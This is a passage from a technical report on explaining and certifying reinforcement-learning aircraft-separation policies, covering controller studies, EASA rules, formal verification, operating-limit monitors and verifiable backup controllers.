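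People who favour explanations argue that an operator who only accepts advice gradually loses track of the situation and cannot override the system when it fails. The Bluebird controllers' diagnoses support this view, as do the MAHALO results, where controllers with more information changed advice they disagreed with. But neither study shows that explanations help a controller take over sooner or more safely. The TAPAS controllers caught the malfunctions without being told how the policy made its choices.

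The opposing view is that explanations add work when time is short and make wrong advice more convincing. The preferences of the ARTIMATION experts and the comments of the TAPAS controllers support the first claim, although both are opinions. Westin and colleagues found that the level of explanation had no significant effect on workload ratings. The most striking evidence for the second claim is the six pilots who chose Hanover, but the trend in MAHALO was towards less acceptance.

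Much of this conflict may come from what the explanations showed. The MAHALO display showed a target distance, and every controller has a personal standard for that distance. The diversion aid showed how well each airport met the system's criteria. Traffic was not one of those criteria, so the explanation may have drawn attention away from it. An explanation may therefore help people catch errors in the information it shows while making them less likely to notice that something is missing.

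Testing that idea would require a trial that varies the explanation on its own and also includes wrong advice. None of these studies did both:

| Study | Varied the explanation on its own? | Included deliberate faults? |
|---|---|---|
| Westin and colleagues | Yes | None reported |
| Hurter and colleagues | Yes | None reported |
| Valle and colleagues | No | Yes, malfunctions |
| Procter and colleagues | No | No, but the agents made mistakes |
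| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes, one recommendation |

Researchers also disagree about when advice should appear. Zhang and colleagues' review reports that people over-rely on recommendations less when they must make an initial decision before seeing them, though users dislike this. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, draw on MAHALO and ARTIMATION to recommend giving advice before the operator has decided. Some ARTIMATION participants said that advice that differed from their own solution made them doubt themselves and slowed them down. Deciding first seems reasonable for a diversion, where pilots may have several minutes, but it would be hard to justify for a turn that has to begin within 20 seconds.

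### Training and displays of constraints

Operators who have no time for explanations during a conflict can study them beforehand. Participants in both TAPAS and ARTIMATION suggested this, and Stefik and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their drone experiment. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend explanations mainly for work without time pressure. They add that explanation matters most when the human and the system disagree, though during an encounter the software would first have to detect the disagreement.

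None of these projects tested whether such training improves later decisions. A team could test this by teaching half of a group of controllers how the policy behaves, including what it ignores, and then giving the whole group the same advice without explanations. The diversion study suggests that telling people about an omission is not enough, so training for a policy that receives no weather data should include exercises in which a thunderstorm makes its advice wrong. Two of the ARTIMATION controllers warned against introducing such tools too early, because trainees might copy the system before developing their own strategies.

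Another alternative to explaining the system's choice is to show the controller which headings would lead to a loss of separation. In the opposite-heading encounter, these run from about 20° left to 8.6° right. A display could shade that range red and leave the controller to choose any heading outside it. If the intruder's track were 2 NM to the right, the red range would run from 8.6° left to 20° right, and the faulty policy's advice to turn 10° right would fall inside it. Like the miss-distance display, the shading would expose that error but not one caused by old radar data.

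MAHALO's diagram was a display of this kind. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers liked it and used it to work out their own solutions, but adding it had no significant overall effect on how they responded to advice. The ARTIMATION heat map followed a similar idea. Some students valued the freedom to find their own solution, while experts disliked the clutter.

Constraint displays can also bias people, as the red runways did. A designer has to decide how serious a limitation must be before the display colours it, and a threshold set too low steers users away from good options. The pilots with continuous highlights overlooked the traffic less often than those with recommendations, but eight pilots per version are too few to show that the difference was real.

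Pilots who have handed over the flying may find it more useful to know when to check the autonomy than to know why the aircraft turned. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and other combat tasks. The pilots flew in a real aircraft through combat manoeuvres while simulated agents appeared to be in control. With the system, their task performance and trust rose and their workload fell. A trial of explanations for fighter pilots should therefore include an attention aid as one of the alternatives and check that pilots still turn their attention to the autonomy when it makes a mistake.

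## Using explanations as evidence for approval

An aviation authority has to judge every turn that a policy might make over years of service, not just one at a time as a controller does. Explanations can help the authority decide whether to approve a policy, but they are not sufficient evidence on their own, and nobody has yet settled how much weight they should have for policies trained with RL.

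### Where the rules stand

Europe's draft rules do not yet cover RL. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA proposed it in response to the EU's AI Act, to support AI in the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the proposal's scope as supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, with RL to follow.

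Comments closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) gave 2026 as the date for that proposal and quoted EASA's wish to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", a description that does not fit keeping airliners apart.

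The proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, from June 2026, includes RL, but it is guidance, not law. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, to be followed by a consolidation phase. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned summary of Issue 3's opening chapters, reports that EASA accepts nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and aims instead to set limits on the uncertainty and manage what remains.

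The main industry standard is also late. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the US are writing it jointly, as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026 that same month. By October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December. A separate report on RL, including a "gap analysis" of the standard, is due on 30 June 2027. If both dates hold, teams with RL policies will have the standard for six months before they have an official account of where it doesn't fit RL.

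The US position is less developed. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), like EASA, is adapting existing safety standards to AI. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of work done between 2021 and 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Congress may not settle the matter soon, since a bill to revise how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft contains nothing specific to AI, according to AVweb's *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill*. Daleo (2026) reported in *Bedford* in November that the FAA was exploring AI for certification projects, but this concerns the agency's own use of AI, not its approval of AI on aircraft.

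Some learned systems are closer to approval. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, as saying that a system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026. Traffic detection is easier to assess than a turn policy because an expert can label the aircraft in a picture, whereas labelling the right turn requires predicting what happens next.

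A company with a turn policy therefore has to prepare its own argument and discuss it with the authority. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges. It suggests that applicants first describe the system's purpose, its limits, the human role, the data, the evidence that it works and the plan for monitoring it in service.

### An argument for approving the turn policy

Suppose the company wants approval for a policy that turns the own aircraft in opposite-direction encounters. Its main claim might be:

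> Within the declared operating limits, the system keeps the aircraft at least 5 NM apart in all but one in 100,000 encounters.

The rate is invented, and an authority might demand a much lower one. Four further claims have to hold for the main one to be believable:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What explanations add |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements describe the right behaviour | Review by controllers and safety engineers | Component Q-values show which goal decided each turn |
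| The policy meets the requirements within its limits | Simulation and formal verification | Changing inputs shows what the policy responds to |
| The system detects when it is outside its limits | Tests on both sides of each limit | A search for changed decisions may find an input with no declared limit |
| The aircraft stay apart if the policy fails | Proof and testing of a backup | A causal model gives the time left to act |

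Explanations are most useful for the first two claims. The reward, for instance, can be wrong even when the policy has learned it perfectly. In the reward decomposition example, route length was the deciding factor against a 15° turn. The component values don't show whether it should have been, but they give the controllers and engineers something specific to approve or reject.

Explanations can also reveal that a policy depends on the wrong input or ignores the right one. For example, a policy that always turns right would pass any test, however large, in which every intruder came from the left. An engineer who searched for an intruder position that made it turn left would find none, suggesting that the policy ignores the intruder's position.

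A missing requirement is harder to notice because the policy violates no written requirement. For example, the initial reward can give waiting for the next radar update the same score as turning now, although controllers would consider waiting a mistake. Once engineers see from the equal scores that a requirement is missing, they can write it, change the reward and retrain the policy.

None of this evidence establishes a failure rate. A policy could fail in every right-hand encounter even if a thousand explanations of its left-hand encounters were accurate. Similarly, an explanation of a turn at 40 NM is not evidence of what the policy will do at 25 NM unless someone runs the policy at that distance. Even for the encounters it covers, an explanation is of little use to an authority until it has passed the fidelity tests.

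### Testing and formal verification

Simulation can support the rate in the main claim. By the sampling rule described earlier, demonstrating a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent encounters without a loss of separation, which is feasible for a two-aircraft simulator. But the result applies only to the kind of traffic the simulator generates, and only if its physics and errors are realistic. The simulator in *MonoRace* predicted lap times well but crash rates badly, and an authority needs the rate of lost separation, which is the equivalent of a crash rate.

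*Formal verification* proves that a property holds for every input in a region, including untested ones. For the turn policy, engineers first prove that the network chooses the same turn throughout the region, and then that this turn is enough everywhere in it.

Take intruders with an offset a between 1.9 and 2.1 NM to the left and a gap L between 38 and 42 NM. Let m be the network's score for 10° right minus its score for the best alternative, so that the policy turns 10° right whenever m is positive. A real network has many neurons, but one is enough to show the method:

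h = max(0, 0.5·a + 0.1·L − 3)

m = 5 − 2h.

The smallest values of a and L give h = 1.75, and the largest give h = 2.25, so m lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Because m is positive throughout the region, the policy turns 10° right everywhere in it.

The second part uses the geometry. The miss distance rises with both the offset and the gap, so the worst case is the corner with the smallest values:

1.9·cos 5° + 38·sin 5° = 5.2 NM.

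This assumes that the turn starts at once. The gap shrinks by 1.6 NM every six seconds, so the guarantee fails if the turn starts more than about nine seconds late. In the earlier example, the instruction, readback and start of the turn took 13 seconds, so the company would have to start sooner or turn further. A 15° turn started 13 seconds late still gives 6.4 NM in the worst corner.

In a deep network, the calculated ranges grow wider from layer to layer because the method allows combinations of values that cannot occur together. The verifier may then fail to prove that a safe region is safe. It can split the region into smaller ones and check each one, but the computation required grows quickly with the number of inputs.

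A proof also covers only what its equations include. These equations assume that the intruder flies straight, so the proof guarantees nothing if it turns. Farooq and Iqbal found that proving something about a surrogate tree helps little if the network then controls the aircraft.

### Monitoring operating limits and confidence

Tests and proofs hold only within the conditions they cover, so the system has to detect when it has left them. EASA calls the limits for the learned part of a system its *operational design domain* (ODD). In Issue 2 of the Concept Paper, EASA sets four objectives on this:

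- **EXP-04:** the system can indicate how confident it is in its output, based on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty.
- **EXP-05:** it monitors whether its inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution.
- **EXP-06:** it monitors whether its outputs are within set performance limits.
- **EXP-07:** it monitors whether its confidence is within a set level.

If the policy that always turns right meets an intruder 2 NM to the right, a range check finds nothing unusual as long as the ODD allows offsets of up to 8 NM on either side. A distribution check should raise an alarm, since no intruder in training was on the right. An output check that predicts the miss distance would also catch the turn, because the predicted 1.5 NM is far too close.

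Confidence is the least reliable of the four here. A PPO policy might give the right turn a probability of 99% only because it never learned to do anything else. Engineers often train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty, but networks trained on the same one-sided traffic would probably all agree. The applicant should check that about 99% of the turns marked 99% safe keep 5 NM of separation, including when the intruder is on the right.

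Somebody also has to decide which quantities the ODD contains. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose a procedure for this:

1. Describe who will use the system, for what, and in which situations.
2. List the conditions in which the whole system must work.
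3. Divide the system into functions and identify those that a learned component will perform.
4. Derive the ODD of that component from the conditions for the whole system.
5. Use the ODD to help choose the network's inputs.

They applied it to PYCASX, which uses neural networks to compress the large decision tables of ACAS X. An earlier ODD for the same task, from an EASA research project, had only six quantities. It left out how quickly the aircraft can turn and whether it is an aeroplane or a helicopter. Werner and colleagues point out that a system will not monitor a quantity missing from its ODD, so it could operate outside its intended conditions without warning.

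Their own ODD sets the pilot's reaction time to zero and assumes no GPS error, so taken literally it excludes every flight with a human pilot. The format also lists a separate range for each quantity and cannot link them, a weakness they acknowledge. In the worked example, seemingly sensible limits for a 10° turn, such as offsets of 0 to 8 NM and gaps of 35 to 80 NM, include an intruder dead ahead at 40 NM, where that turn gives only 3.5 NM.

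The procedure fully met eight of the 11 requirements that Werner and colleagues took from Issue 2 and partly met the other three. Those requirements are mostly about describing the system, such as naming its users and dividing up its functions. Werner and colleagues say that meeting them is necessary but does not make a complete case for approval.

### A simpler controller that takes over

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a safe response. One common design pairs the learned policy with a backup controller simple enough to verify. The policy flies until the aircraft reaches a set boundary, where the backup takes over while it still has room to act.

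For the worked example, let the backup turn the own aircraft 30° in whichever direction increases the miss distance. Both aircraft fly at the same speed, so a 30° turn rotates their relative path by 15°. The worst case is an exact collision course. If the aircraft are a distance R apart when the turn starts, they will then pass R·sin 15° apart, and 5 NM of separation requires

R ≥ 5 / sin 15° = 19.3 NM.

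In the 30 seconds allowed for the aircraft to respond and the six more allowed for a radar update, the aircraft close by up to 9.6 NM, which puts the boundary at about 29 NM. If they are that close and the predicted miss distance is under 5 NM, the backup takes over. Inside the boundary, the software must also block any policy command that would bring the predicted miss distance below 5 NM, since there might no longer be room to recover.

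The backup works without any knowledge of the network. With an intruder 2 NM to the right, the policy that always turns right would bring the aircraft to 29 NM from each other, on course to pass 1.5 NM apart. The backup would then widen the gap so that they passed about 6.5 NM apart. A sound policy that turned 10° in the correct direction at 40 NM would never trigger the backup.

The backup depends on correct positions. On the flight with the frozen radar feed, a backup using the same feed would also have predicted a safe pass and done nothing. Suppose the policy fails in one encounter in 1,000 and the backup in one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one encounter in ten million. If a frozen feed causes both to fail in one encounter in 100,000, they fail together about 100 times as often. The backup therefore needs its own source of positions, and the applicant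 has to look for other shared causes of failure.

Existing proposals contain similar designs. Werner and colleagues describe a "Safety Net" for ACAS X, a hybrid architecture that saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. Ensuring correctness is easier for ACAS X than for most RL policies because the compressed data can be checked against the original tables. For Level 3 systems, according to mefby, Issue 3 proposes an independent oversight system that would monitor them as an attentive human would.

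A simple backup is much harder to write for crowded airspace. Turning 30° away from one aircraft may lead straight towards another, and a backup that handles five aircraft and a thunderstorm may need nearly as much verification as the policy.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), of Delft University of Technology, give the most detailed proposal for RL in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*. They sort applications into four levels by the worst harm an application could cause and how much authority it has. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it and adds more. The table gives two of the requirements as they apply to deep networks.

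| Level | Worst consequence | Evidence about the policy's behaviour | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Smaller safety margins that a person can make up | Examples of success in expected cases | Declare that existing functions still work |
| C | Discomfort, inefficiency or a few injuries | Examples covering the expected range | Extensive robustness tests |
| B | Possible deaths | Use limited to combinations of states and actions already tested | New certification |
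| A | Many deaths | As for B | New certification after any change |

Ribeiro and colleagues consider full explainability achievable for policies stored in tables, where an engineer can examine every state and its action. They consider it impossible for deep networks, although attribution and diagrams of the policy's actions can help. At Levels A and B, they compensate by restricting where the network may operate. Level A also requires safeguards against undesirable actions and a plan for responding when the system detects one. The turn policy would probably belong in A or B, since the paper gives its highest safety rating to preventing losses of separation.

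A rule that limits a network to tested combinations of inputs needs interpretation, because offsets and gaps vary continuously and almost no real encounter will exactly match a test. Even six inputs with 100 values each give 10¹² combinations. The rule makes more sense if "tested" means a region around each test, with formal verification covering the space in between.

The paper also proposes forbidding Level B policies from passing through a temporary "bad" state on the way to a good one. Whether this rules out holding at 40 NM and turning at the next update depends on who defines "bad". A controller would probably say the rule excludes that maneuver.

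Ribeiro and colleagues present all this as a starting point. They had not yet applied it to a real system, and no regulator had adopted it. Still, the requirement to certify again after retraining seems right for explanations as well as performance, because explanations differed widely between the networks that Rountree and colleagues trained.

### Should approval depend on explainability?

One argument for making explainability a condition of approval is that testing can miss flawed reasoning. Engineers usually choose test traffic with the same assumptions they used for training traffic, so a policy can perform well in tests even if it makes the right decisions for the wrong reasons. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that accuracy alone does not satisfy certification, because engineers also have to establish a model's limits and find where its confidence falls. Another argument is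 that after a loss of separation, an authority must decide whether to let other aircraft keep using the same policy. If nobody can find the cause, the authority can only guess whether the fault will recur.

Opponents of such a condition can reply that approval is meant to prevent accidents, and that a readable system may have more of them. If a network loses separation once in 100,000 encounters and a decision tree does so once in 20,000, requiring the tree would mean five times as many losses of separation. A convincing but false explanation could also win approval for a bad policy. Testing with intruders on both sides would be enough to find the fault in the policy that always turns right, without an explanation. An independent backup also protects against faults that no explanation has revealed.

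EASA's position has elements of both. Explainability is a theme of its framework, but EASA also wants the effort to match the risk and the reliance placed on the system. It would let some AI tools used by aviation organisations go without qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. That provision does not cover a policy flying an aircraft, though the reasoning is similar. mefby reports a further idea in Issue 3, that a system which makes operations safer overall might qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

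Much of the disagreement depends on whether a simple backup exists for the task. One exists for two aircraft on opposite headings, and engineers can verify it fully. Detailed explanations of the network are then useful mainly for finding faults during development and after incidents, and an authority would struggle to justify refusing approval because some of the network's reasoning remained unclear. For a policy that manages a whole sector, writing such a backup may be impossible. The safety case then depends more on the network itself, and an authority has better reason to insist on knowing what the network responds to.

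"Explainable" is too vague to be a useful condition for approval. An authority could instead require particular findings, for example that the direction of the turn depends on which side the intruder is on, and that no input without a declared limit can reverse it. The applicant could establish these findings with any method that passes the fidelity tests, and an inspector could check them by running the policy. This approach is close to EXP-02, whose goals already include the absence of unintended behaviour.
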